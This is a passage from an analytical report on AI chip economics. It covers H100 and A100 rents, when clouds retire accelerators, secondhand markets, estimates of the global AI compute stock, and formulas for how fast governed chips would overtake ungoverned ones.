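Such swaps are rarer than one would expect from the arithmetic. The owner has to get hold of B200s, and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in July 2026 that demand exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment". If chips are scarcer than power, new ones go into new or half-empty halls and the old ones stay where they are. The new equipment also may not fit the old hall. According to DSHR's Blog, data centers now under construction probably won't be able to house even Nvidia's next major generation of racks. If the equipment doesn't fit, the owner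 has to rebuild the hall and lose months of rent before earning anything from the better chips.

By the retirement condition, the displaced H100s also still make money at any other site with spare power and hosting costs no higher than those in the table. A local power shortage therefore moves old chips to other sites but doesn't remove them from the stock. Only a shortage at nearly every possible site would push large numbers of working chips into storage or scrap.

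### Rents from 2023 to late 2026

H100 rental prices fell sharply for two years and then began to rise. The prices up to September 2026 are from Zeoli, and the October figures are from EconoTimes.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Not specified |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
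| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Neocloud transactions |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |

The fall from $3.60 to $1.70 looks steeper than it was because the figures mix different types of price, and customers who commit to a one-year contract get a discount. The recovery is clear, however, because contract prices, considered on their own, rose 38 percent in five months. H100 rents were still rising in the week to 28 November.

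Renting one Nvidia Hopper chip (the H100's generation) around the clock costs about $24,000 a year, even though its successor, Blackwell, has been shipping in volume for well over a year. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted that when Blackwell began shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away".

The A100 has a longer price history. Amazon first rented it out at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and it now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a decline that Zeoli calculates at 18 percent a year. This probably overstates the decline a little, because the starting point is a big cloud company's list price and smaller companies charge less. Zeoli puts the running cost at $0.40 an hour, so the six-year-old design still earns about three times what it costs to run. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, when the design will be nine years old.

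If H100 rents also fell by 18 percent a year from $2.74, they would reach the high-cost break-even point of $1.76 in about two years and the low-cost point of $0.77 in a little over six. Owners would then switch off their H100s between about the end of 2028 and early 2033, roughly six to ten years after the H100's release. This is a simple extrapolation, and rents can depart far from a smooth curve, as they did when they rose in 2026.

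An accelerator earns most of its income in its early years. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it then earns about $12,000 a year, its six-year total is roughly $101,000, about half of it from the first two years. Someone who paid the same $40,000 in mid-2025 would have missed the two best years and would earn only about $38,700 in three years.

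If Burry's shorter life applied to that later buyer, the chip would never pay for itself. But after three bad years the buyer would still own a chip that makes about $12,000 a year, so they would have every reason to keep it running. Falling rental prices can therefore ruin investors long before they reduce the compute stock.

### What a glut of new chips would do

DSHR's Blog makes the strongest case that accelerators will be retired early. It argues that old chips still earn money because buyers cannot get enough new ones, which would earn much more, and that the old chips will lose their value once supply catches up.

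If anyone could buy as many new chips as they liked, competition would push the rent of a B200 down towards its full cost. From the figures above, that cost is roughly $2.10 an hour: $1.43 for the chip, $0.16 for power and $0.51 for hosting, which is the H100's low-case hosting cost scaled up to 2.0 kilowatts. At 70 percent use, the owner would have to charge about $3.00 an hour. The owner of an H100 needs an hourly rent of $0.77 in the low case. Customers would pay that much for an H100 only if a B200 did less than about 3.9 times as much work.

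Kshirsagar says Blackwell chips run inference four to five times as fast as H100s. If the market were full of cheap Blackwell chips, H100s would therefore lose the inference jobs where Blackwell has that advantage. They would stay in use for jobs where the gap is smaller, and at sites where the owner pays less for hosting. At late 2026 prices, a B200 rents for about 3.5 times as much as an H100. Many customers therefore seem to value the B200 nearly in proportion to its speed.

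So the blog is right that scarcity protects old chips, although "vanish" is too strong. A glut would probably end the H100's working life several years earlier for owners with high costs, but only if it cut the price of new computing power by two-thirds from its present level. Rents were rising in late 2026.

### How old chips were when clouds withdrew them

Past withdrawals are the most direct evidence of when large owners stop using working chips. *On GPU Depreciation*, by Ornn, a company that sells financial products tied to compute prices, gives withdrawal dates for chips in Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Zeoli adds Google Cloud's withdrawal of its last P100s on 21 September 2026. The K80, P100 and V100 were Nvidia's leading data-center GPUs before the A100.

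| Chip | Release | Withdrawal | Age of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | Azure, 2023 | About 9 years |
| P100 | 2016 | Azure, 2023 | About 7 years |
| P100 | 2016 | Google Cloud, 2026 | About 10 years |
| V100 | 2017 | Azure, 2025 | About 8 years |

Zeoli gives lower ages in two cases, about seven years for the K80 and nine for Google's P100s, perhaps by counting from when the clouds first offered them. Either way, the clouds withdrew each chip more than six years after the design's release. According to Zeoli, hardware failure was not the reason for any of these withdrawals.

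The table gives the age of each chip design, and individual chips were often younger. A V100 that Microsoft installed in 2020 would have been only five years old when Azure stopped offering it. Microsoft may also have removed many of its V100s before then. The typical chip probably served for less time than the ages in the table, though these dates don't show how much less.

The end of software support can lead owners to retire chips sooner. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its main programming software, CUDA, with version 13.0 in August 2025, a month before Azure withdrew the chip. Older versions still run on a V100, but customers who want the newest tools need a newer chip. Nvidia could hasten the retirement of ungoverned chips by ending support for them sooner, but this would annoy nearly all of its customers.

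The K80, P100 and V100 may not be a good guide to the H100. Clouds bought them before the AI boom, in much smaller numbers, and had less reason to compete for power and floor space. Current chips also cost more to house, but demand for old chips is much stronger now than it was when the K80 was nine years old. The A100 contract to 2029 and the H100's break-even range of six to ten years both fit the old pattern. A reasonable working assumption is that owners scrap few working chips within six years of a design's release and most within ten. A glut of new chips would lead owners to scrap them sooner.

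### Where the chips go next

Owners often keep a chip in the same building and give it easier work. theCUBE Research describes a "value cascade" in which a GPU trains the largest models for two years, serves customers who need quick answers for the next two, and then handles work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight. This is a model of how owners could use their chips, and theCUBE Research did not track real chips.

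Smaller companies keep renting out chips that the big clouds have dropped. In September 2026, a year after Azure had withdrawn its V100s, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* still listed V100s from about $0.05 an hour. A V100 draws about 300 watts, so with the same proportion of overheads as the H100, its electricity costs about $0.05 an hour at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. The lowest listed price therefore just covers the chip's power, which is about where the retirement condition predicts that owners would stop running it. That offer may come from someone with very cheap electricity or a machine that would otherwise sit idle, so most V100s probably earn more.

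Other owners sell their chips. The *Wall Street Journal* found that H100s in their third year sold for less than half the price of new ones, or under $15,000 if a new chip costs $30,000. This is the only widely quoted resale price for the H100, and National Law Review repeats it. The report dates from December 2025, soon after rents hit bottom, so prices may have risen since. At the October 2026 rent and the running costs in the table, a buyer who paid $15,000 would earn between $6,000 and $12,100 a year and recover the money in about 15 to 30 months, not counting the cost of the server and installation. Even with those costs left out, the estimate suggests that working H100s will find buyers as long as rents hold up. Firm secondhand prices for A100s are harder to find than rents, but owners have little reason to scrap a chip that earns three times its running cost.

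Bitcoin miners often install their machines in shipping containers, and when the machines are no longer profitable in a place with expensive electricity, the owners ship them somewhere cheaper. DSHR's Blog notes that nobody had done this with Nvidia's racks by early 2026, because the racks place much heavier demands on their surroundings. An air-cooled server with eight H100s should be easier to move than a liquid-cooled Blackwell rack, so today's oldest AI chips may prove more mobile than their successors.

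A financial crash would put many more chips on the market at once. Zeoli notes that lenders usually want loans secured on GPUs repaid within three to five years. If a neocloud failed before repaying its loans, its lenders would presumably try to sell the chips or find another company to run them. Kshirsagar compares the AI boom with the telecom bust of the early 2000s, when 47 local carriers went bankrupt and other companies could buy their fibre-optic cable cheaply and use it for decades. Kshirsagar argues that chips would be less of a bargain, because a company with three-year-old hardware cannot compete with rivals that run the current generation. That may be true for a company that needs customers, but a buyer who wants computing power for its own use and doesn't have to match anyone's prices could still find the chips useful.

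None of these transfers shrinks the compute stock. Very little is known about the size of the trade. The prices above come from scattered deals and listings, which don't show how many chips are resold each year, who buys them or which countries they end up in. The charge Amazon took for early retirements doesn't show whether the company sold, dismantled or scrapped the machines. A low resale price could mean that owners are selling off large numbers of chips, or that so few are for sale that a handful of deals set the price.

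Resale volumes are probably still small relative to the total stock, because most chips are young. Zeoli calculates that in a fleet growing by 50 percent a year, 61 percent of the cards are two years old or younger. High rental prices also give owners a reason to keep older chips. The large batches of H100s bought in 2023 and 2024 will reach their sixth year in 2029 and 2030, when a much bigger secondhand market could develop. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool might show where some of these chips go, but only if the new owners keep using it.

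## How fast the stock of AI compute is growing

Owners keep accelerators for years, so a rule on new chips can quickly cover a large share of computing power only if the industry keeps delivering far more than is already installed, as it has since 2022. Nobody counts the world's accelerators directly. Most public totals come from Epoch AI, which estimates deliveries largely from what chipmakers tell investors. Its quarterly estimates add up to a stock of about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023 and 16.5 million in September 2025. If recent growth has held, the stock will reach about 57 million by the end of 2026.

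### Turning revenue into chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter, but not how many chips of each design it sold. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain how they fill the gap. They divide the revenue among the designs, mostly using what executives said on earnings calls, and then apply an estimated price:

H100e delivered = revenue from the design ÷ average price × H100e per chip

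The estimates imply sales of about $23 billion in the third quarter of 2025 for the B300, a newer version of Blackwell. At about $43,000 each, that is 541,000 chips. Each counts as about 2.5 H100e, for a total of 1.37 million H100e.

Prices are uncertain because large buyers negotiate them privately. The B300's average price, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from $38,000 to $49,000. You et al. therefore run a simulation that draws many combinations of plausible prices and sales shares. They report the median and a 90 percent interval, which for most entries extends from the median by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction.

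In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive disclosed sales of 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so the combined totals differ by only about 2 percent. However, this check is not fully independent. After You and colleagues fixed a programming error in January 2026, the model estimated more Hoppers than Nvidia had apparently sold. They then raised their price assumptions, which lowered the estimate.

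Google buys its TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, and neither company publishes the price. You et al. estimate it by adding up the cost of a TPU's parts and assuming that Broadcom keeps a profit margin of about 60 percent. They also have to guess which design was in production in each quarter. When experts told them that Google switches designs faster than they had assumed, they raised their estimate of the TPUs' total computing power by 36 percent and their estimate of the number of chips by only 5 percent.

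The Amazon figures are the least certain. Satellite data and Amazon's own statements suggest that two campuses built for the AI developer Anthropic hold about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. You and colleagues judge that this is about half of all Trainium2 chips, so they estimate 2.5 million in total. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts, whose estimates for its main 2025 chip range from about 300,000 to 653,000. Huawei is too small for this disagreement to change the world total much.

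### What the total leaves out

The count covers five chip designers. It omits smaller ones, including Meta, which has custom chips made by Broadcom. It also omits chips sold before 2022, or before 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The true number of chips delivered is therefore somewhat higher.

Retirements have the opposite effect, and Epoch AI does not subtract them, but they have made little difference so far. By the quarterly estimates, the average H100e in the stock was less than ten months old in September 2025. Even at the pessimistic failure rate of 9 percent a year, about 7 percent of the stock would have failed by then.

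The delay between delivery and operation is a bigger problem, because many delivered chips are still waiting for a building or a power connection. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year and every chip waits three months, the compute in operation is about 20 percent below the delivered total. With a six-month wait, it is about 37 percent below. Good figures for the average wait are hard to find. Governed chips would also have to wait, so a six-month delay would push back any crossover in operating compute by about six months.

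### The newest total

Epoch AI's January 2026 total was more than 15 million H100e. Those chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. The TPU figures were revised later that month, and the first two rows of this table add up the revised estimates. The last two rows are partly or wholly projections.

| End of year | Stock | Additions during the year |
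|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.3 million H100e |
| 2024 | 6.9 million | 5.3 million |
| 2025 | About 21 million | About 15 million |
| 2026 | About 57 million | About 36 million |

The projections start from the 3.89 million H100e delivered in the third quarter of 2025 and assume that quarterly deliveries grow by a factor of 2.5 each year. The result for 2025 is close to the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI uses in an article on how much compute frontier developers have.

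A *New York Times* article from July 2026, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, put the number of AI chips in the world's data centers at about 20 million. That figure was probably out of date, whether it meant physical chips or H100e, because the quarterly estimates already include 19 million physical chips by September 2025.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) provides newer evidence for the 2026 row. It found that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Applied to the 16.5 million H100e of September 2025, that growth gives 43 million a year later, compared with 45 million in the projection. Both figures rest on the same sales data, so their agreement is little evidence that the data are right. Allowing for an error of 1.5 times either way, the stock at the end of 2026 could be about 40 to 85 million H100e.

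### Why the published growth rates differ

Four growth rates are in circulation, and they are easy to confuse.

| Growth per year | What grew | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | Total computing power of Nvidia's chips | Since 2019 |
| 3.3 times | Compute sold per quarter, all five designers | Since 2022 |
| 2.5 times | Compute sold per quarter | Since 2024 |
| 2.6 times | Total computing capacity | One year, reported in November 2026 |

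The rate of 2.3 comes from Epoch AI's older count of Nvidia chips. It is a poor guide to current growth because it covers only one company and includes several years before ChatGPT sharply increased demand for accelerators.

Epoch AI describes the rate of 3.3 (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1) as growth in total capacity, but obtained it by fitting a trend to quarterly sales. Like the rate of 2.5, it therefore measures growth in sales, but over a longer period. That period includes 2023, when the first big wave of H100s raised quarterly sales about sixfold, from 0.09 to 0.53 million H100e. In the same data, sales grew at a yearly rate of only 2.6 from the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025.

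Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the stock of AI compute is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Sales in the first Rubin quarters should show whether the apparent slowdown is more than a lull.

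### More chips and better chips

Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, quarterly additions grew from 1.36 to 3.89 million H100e, or 2.9 times. The number of chips rose only from 2.25 to 2.70 million. The rest came from the average chip, which went from 0.6 to 1.44 H100e:

1.2 times more chips × 2.4 times more compute per chip = 2.9 times more compute

This split makes technical progress look faster than it was, because part of the gain per chip comes from putting more silicon in each chip. A Blackwell GPU contains two large pieces of silicon in one package, and Nvidia's chief executive counts them as two GPUs.

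Power and money are better measures of effort. By the ratings and prices in the same dataset, quarterly chip deliveries rose over the year from about 1.1 to 2.1 gigawatts and from about $29 billion to $51 billion. (The power figures exclude Amazon's oldest chips, which have no rating in the dataset.) Compute per watt improved about 1.4 times and compute per dollar about 1.6 times, so the 2.9-fold increase in compute came mainly from using about twice the power and spending nearly twice the money.

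One year that includes a change of chip generation is weak evidence of a trend. But AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection, drew on a longer historical trend and assumed that chip efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, which is close to the gain per watt.

Google's supply shows how quickly better chips can raise total compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with the combined compute of 2 million H100e. Broadcom shipped 65 percent more chips and twice as much compute as in the previous quarter. The earlier estimates give Google about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, equivalent to 0.8 million H100e. If the two sets of estimates are comparable, almost the same number of chips now provides 2.5 times the compute.

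### Why the stock can grow faster than the additions

If additions grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock ends up growing at that rate too. After a surge, however, a year's additions are very large compared with the stock, and the stock keeps growing fast even when additions slow down. Leaving out retirements:

growth of the stock = 1 + (additions during the year ÷ stock at the start)

In the year to September 2025, the industry added 11.6 million H100e to a stock of 5.0 million. The stock grew by a factor of 3.3, while quarterly additions grew by a factor of 2.9. If additions had then stayed at 11.6 million a year, the stock would still have grown 70 percent in the next year and 41 percent in the year after.

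Applying the growth rate of additions directly to the stock therefore produces a wrong forecast. The error is small at present, because additions grow about 2.5-fold a year and the stock about 2.6-fold, but it becomes large if additions slow suddenly.

### Whether the pace can last

For now, there is enough demand for AI compute. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Rising rents for old H100s also suggest that demand is outpacing supply.

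Packaging and memory have been the tightest limits on manufacturing accelerators. An accelerator needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside its processor, and a factory has to join the two with an advanced packaging process. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies these two steps, not the production of processors, as the bottlenecks of 2025. Asianet Newsable's report on the International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook still lists both among the shortages that limit growth. But manufacturers can expand both within a few years, and Broadcom's doubling in a single quarter suggests that a big customer can still get much more compute from the supply chain at short notice.

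Electricity looks harder to supply. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports the agency's finding that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centers. The property company JLL expects the world's total data center capacity, including data centers not used for AI, to grow by 97 gigawatts, from 103 to 200, by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*.

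If compute grew 2.5 times a year and compute per watt improved 1.4 times a year, each year's new chips would need about 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's. Epoch AI finds that a whole data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips' ratings, so the chips delivered in late 2025 were taking up about 4 gigawatts of data center capacity a quarter. On those assumptions, new chips would need about 28 gigawatts in 2026, 51 in 2027 and 91 in 2028. These chips would use up JLL's entire increase by early 2028.

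JLL's forecast may be too low. It implies an average of roughly 20 gigawatts a year, and the chips sold in 2026 already seem to need more than that. Either builders are moving faster than JLL expects, or many chips are drawing less than their ratings or waiting for power. Still, correcting a modest forecasting error would not close the gap in 2028. The 93 large "AI factories" that Morales mentions have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, enough for only about one year of deliveries at the 2027 rate.

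Funding also becomes a constraint at about the same time. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and argues that a further acceleration in compute production would require dramatic economic changes. Even at the present pace, the amount of compute bought grows 2.5 times a year. Since a dollar buys about 1.6 times as much compute each year, spending would have to grow about 1.55 times a year to keep up. If spending on buildings and other items grows at the same rate as spending on chips, the total would rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to about $2.4 trillion in 2028 and $3.7 trillion in 2029. Spending in 2027 and 2028 alone would come to about $4 trillion, the figure Morales reports for spending up to 2030.

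The largest buyers are becoming less able to pay for this growth from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw down savings. They can do this for several years if lenders expect AI revenue to keep growing, but a loss of confidence would now slow construction much sooner than it would have in 2024.

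### Three growth cases

The later forecasts use three cases. Each assumes a fixed yearly growth rate for additions, not for the stock, and starts from a projected stock of 57 million H100e and projected additions of 36 million H100e during 2026. The totals do not account for retirements.

| Case | Growth of additions per year | Stock, end of 2027 | Stock, end of 2028 | Stock, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
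| Continued | 2.5 times | 147 million H100e | 372 million | 2.3 billion |
| Slower | 1.5 times | 111 million | 192 million | About 500 million |
| Near-stagnant | 1.1 times | 97 million | 140 million | About 240 million |

The continued case requires power and spending to keep growing at the rates above. That is plausible for 2027, because buyers usually order chips and buildings well before delivery. It is hard to believe for 2029 or 2030 unless AI earns enough to pay for a much larger share of the world's construction and electricity.

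The slower case is roughly what happens if annual power installations or spending level off while chips keep improving, and it doesn't require a crash. If the industry installs the same number of gigawatts every year, better efficiency alone multiplies the compute added by about 1.4 each year. If it spends the same number of dollars every year, the multiple is about 1.6. Growth will probably stay close to the continued case through 2027 and move towards the slower one from 2028.

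If chips kept improving 1.6 times a year per dollar, spending would have to fall by about 30 percent every year to hold growth to the near-stagnant case's 1.1 times a year. A financial crash could cause that for a year or two, as could a long interruption at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures and packages most advanced accelerators. Growth would probably recover afterwards, so four years at this rate is more a stress test than a prediction.

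Even in the near-stagnant case, the stock grows by 70 percent in 2027 because additions are already large. Retirements matter more here than in the other cases because old chips make up a larger share of a slow-growing stock. If 5 percent of the stock failed or was scrapped each year, the 2030 total would be about 10 percent lower in the near-stagnant case but only 3 percent lower in the continued case.

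## How quickly a new kind of chip overtakes the installed stock

If the stock of AI compute grows 2.5 times in a year, chips delivered during that year make up 60 percent of it at the end, even if owners scrap nothing. How long old chips last makes little difference at this rate of growth. A rule that put governance features into every new chip could cover half the world's AI compute in about nine months. In practice it would take longer, mainly because some manufacturers would probably escape the rule and factories would need time to switch.

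### The turnover formula

Suppose that from some date every new chip is governed, and that the stock on that date, *S*, is entirely ungoverned. Each year owners retire a fraction *d* of their chips. After *T* years, the ungoverned compute still in use is

ungoverned stock = *S* × e<sup>−*dT*</sup>

where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Meanwhile the whole stock, old and new, has grown at a continuous rate *r*:

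total stock = *S* × e<sup>*rT*</sup>

Dividing the first line by the second gives the ungoverned share, and everything else is governed:

governed share = 1 − e<sup>−(*r* + *d*)*T*</sup>

The crossover comes when this share reaches one half:

crossover time = ln 2 ÷ (*r* + *d*) = 0.693 ÷ (*r* + *d*)

Time is measured from the first deliveries of governed chips, which may come years after a law passes. The rate *r* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth multiple, so for 2.5-fold growth it is 0.916, not 1.5. It measures growth after retirements, so a higher *d* at the same *r* means that manufacturers deliver more chips to replace the ones that owners scrap.

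With 2.5-fold annual growth and no retirements, governed chips make up half the stock after 0.693 ÷ 0.916 = 0.76 years, 84 percent after two years, and 90 percent after two and a half. This agrees with Epoch AI's remark that two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

### Why chip life matters so little in fast growth

The table gives the crossover time in years for different combinations of growth and retirement.

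| Yearly growth of the stock | No retirement | 5 percent a year | 10 percent a year | 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 times | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 times | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1.1 times | 7.3 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| No growth | Never | 13.9 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

At 2.5-fold growth, retiring 10 percent of the chips each year brings the crossover forward by only a month, from 0.76 to 0.68 years. At 1.3-fold growth, the same retirement rate brings it forward by almost nine months, from 2.6 to 1.9 years. The formula adds the growth and retirement rates together, so retirement has little effect when growth is fast. If the stock doesn't grow at all, new chips can gain a share only by replacing old ones, and the time to crossover depends entirely on how long chips stay in use.

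As long as the stock keeps growing this fast, the date when governed chips would take over should therefore depend little on how long GPUs last. Even GATE's loss rate of 30 percent a year, which the failure records don't support, would bring that date forward by less than three months.

Epoch AI found something similar when it tested its older estimate of Nvidia's installed compute. The estimate assumes chips last five years on average. Changing this to three or nine years left the growth rate at 2.3 times a year and kept the total between 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second.

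### If every chip lasts equally long

The basic formula assumes that a new chip is as likely to leave the stock this year as an old one. This is unrealistic because owners probably scrap few working chips before a design is six years old and most by the time it is ten. The opposite extreme is to assume that every chip lasts exactly *L* years.

In a stock that doesn't grow, owners would then replace the oldest 1/*L* of their chips each year, and governed chips would make up half the stock after *L*/2 years. With a six-year life, that takes three years. Retiring one-sixth of all chips at random each year gives the same average life but delays the crossover to 4.2 years, because some of the retired chips are governed ones and more of the old chips stay in use.

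For a stock that has long been growing at a steady rate, the fixed-life version becomes

governed share = (1 − e<sup>−*rT*</sup>) ÷ (1 − e<sup>−*rL*</sup>), for *T* up to *L*

This gives the following crossover times in years.

| Life of every chip | Stock grows 2.5 times a year | Stock grows 1.3 times a year | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.69 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 years | 0.75 | 1.9 | 3 |
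| 10 years | 0.76 | 2.4 | 5 |

More than tripling the life of every chip delays the crossover by less than a month in the fast-growing stock, but by three and a half years in the stock that doesn't grow.

Actual retirements should fall between the random and fixed-lifetime versions. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's compute, for example, assumes a bell curve of lifetimes centred on five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The choice of retirement pattern hardly matters when the stock is growing fast.

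### When deliveries suddenly slow down

The formula assumes that the stock grows at one steady rate, so it can be badly wrong if growth has just changed. After a boom, using the growth rate of additions from the three growth cases as *r* greatly overstates the wait.

Suppose for simplicity that every chip delivered from the start of 2027 were governed, though no one expects this. If no chips were retired, governed chips would match the older stock once deliveries since that date reached 57 million H100e, the amount that already existed.

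| Growth of additions per year | Crossover if this rate is used as *r* | Crossover from adding up deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.76 years | 0.73 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 1.1 times | 7.3 years | 1.4 years |

In the near-stagnant case, the industry delivers about 40 million H100e in 2027 and 44 million in 2028, so combined deliveries pass 57 million well before the end of 2028. Retiring 10 percent of the chips each year would shorten the wait only from 1.4 to 1.3 years. Chip life therefore matters only after growth has been slow for several years.

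If a rule started in 2031, after four years of almost no growth, the installed stock would be much larger relative to yearly deliveries. The crossover would take 3.6 years without retirements and 2.6 years with retirements of 10 percent a year. If growth slows in the meantime, delaying a rule can therefore push back the crossover by more than the length of the delay.

### When only some new chips are governed

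If a constant share *c* of the added compute is governed and both kinds of chip retire at the same rate, the formula needs only one more factor:

governed share = *c* × (1 − e<sup>−(*r* + *d*)*T*</sup>)

The part in brackets rises towards 1, so the governed share rises towards *c* and never passes it. With coverage of 50 percent or less, governed chips never become the majority, however fast the stock grows. With higher coverage, solving for one half gives

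crossover time = −ln(1 − 1 ÷ 2*c*) ÷ (*r* + *d*)

With no retirements, the wait rises steeply as coverage approaches one half.

| Coverage | Stock grows 2.5 times a year | Stock grows 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.76 years | 2.6 years |
| 90 percent | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| 80 percent | 1.07 | 3.7 |
| 70 percent | 1.37 | 4.8 |
| 60 percent | 1.96 | 6.8 |
| 55 percent | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| 50 percent or less | Never | Never |

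A rule that applied only to Nvidia would have covered roughly 60 percent of new compute in late 2025. Nvidia supplied 61 percent of all compute additions in the third quarter of that year, according to Epoch AI's sales estimates. If rivals had then taken six percentage points of Nvidia's share, the crossover would have taken 2.6 years instead of about two, and if they had taken eleven, it would never have happened.

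Errors in the sales data are large enough that coverage estimated at 55 percent might really be 50 percent, so published figures could not show whether governed chips would eventually become a majority. At 90 percent coverage, an error of the same size changes the wait for a majority by about a month.

If owners scrapped ungoverned chips sooner than governed ones, governed chips could reach a majority with coverage slightly below half. But owners might well keep ungoverned chips longer, because those chips could be worth more to anyone who wants to avoid oversight.

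### A gradual production ramp

Manufacturers don't switch a whole product line overnight. If coverage rises steadily from zero to its final level over *R* years, and the ramp ends before the crossover, then

extra wait = ln[(e<sup>*kR*</sup> − 1) ÷ *kR*] ÷ *k*, where *k* = *r* + *d*

A ramp delays the crossover by slightly more than half the ramp's length. At 2.5-fold growth with no retirements, a one-year ramp to full coverage adds 0.54 years, so the crossover takes 1.3 years instead of 0.76. With a two-year ramp, it takes 1.9 years. Partial coverage adds a further delay. With a one-year ramp to 60 percent coverage, the crossover takes 2.5 years, more than three times as long as with immediate full coverage.

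The Blackwell generation's share of Nvidia's new compute rose faster at first than it would have in a linear ramp. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell provided 41 percent of the compute Nvidia added in the last quarter of 2024, then 77, 87 and 95 percent in the next three quarters. Replacing the last few percent of older chips in new sales can take years. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, from The Decoder, reported in January 2026 that the H100 had dropped below 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue, more than three years after it went on sale.

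Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is now starting its own ramp. It earned $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* had described this ramp as the fastest in Nvidia's history.

That is true in dollars but not as a share of Nvidia's data center revenue. That revenue was $107.6 billion for the quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026, so Rubin accounted for about 19 percent. Blackwell earned $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that this was about a third of data center revenue. As Nvidia grows, a new design has to displace far more sales of the old one to reach the same share. Rubin's share of added compute is probably above 19 percent, since new generations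 usually provide more compute per dollar.

A new design can also be delayed before its ramp begins. I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* forecasts that Blackwell will dominate those shipments throughout 2026. Any delay to a new generation would also delay the governance features built into it.

### How long Nvidia's past generations took

No governed chips have shipped in volume, so the closest comparison is how quickly Nvidia's new generations overtook its old ones. Epoch AI's older estimate of installed compute covers Ampere (the A100's generation) and Hopper (the H100's), and its newer sales estimates cover Blackwell. The formula-based times below assume full coverage and use the growth of Nvidia's compute over roughly the first year of each transition.

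| Generation | First shipments | Half of Nvidia's compute | Time taken | Yearly growth | Formula time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | June 2020 | Mid-2021 | About 1.0 years | 2.7 times | 0.7 years |
| Hopper | October 2022 | Spring 2024 | About 1.5 years | 1.9 times | 1.1 years |
| Blackwell | Late 2024 | September 2025 | About 0.9 years | 3.1 times | 0.6 years |

Each takeover took about four or five months longer than the formula predicts. The formula does predict their order correctly, since the generation that arrived during the fastest growth took over most quickly.

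The chips Nvidia sold from 2022 to September 2024 totaled 3.45 million H100e. If all the compute Nvidia added from October 2024 had been Blackwell, Blackwell would have passed that total in late April 2025, after a little under seven months. Blackwell actually passed it in early September, and the whole delay came from Nvidia continuing to sell Hoppers while it ramped up Blackwell.

The partial-coverage formula comes closer. Blackwell made up 79 percent of the compute that Nvidia added over the four quarters to September 2025, and with that share the formula gives 0.88 years. This is only a consistency check, since the 79 percent comes from the same sales that produced the takeover.

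Hopper's gap has several causes. Epoch AI's older series counts chips in operation and assumes they enter operation three months after sale. Nvidia also kept selling A100s through 2023. Finally, Nvidia's installed compute grew unevenly, rising by about 19 percent between the first and third quarters of 2023 and then by 60 percent over the next two quarters, so most of the new Hoppers arrived late in the takeover.

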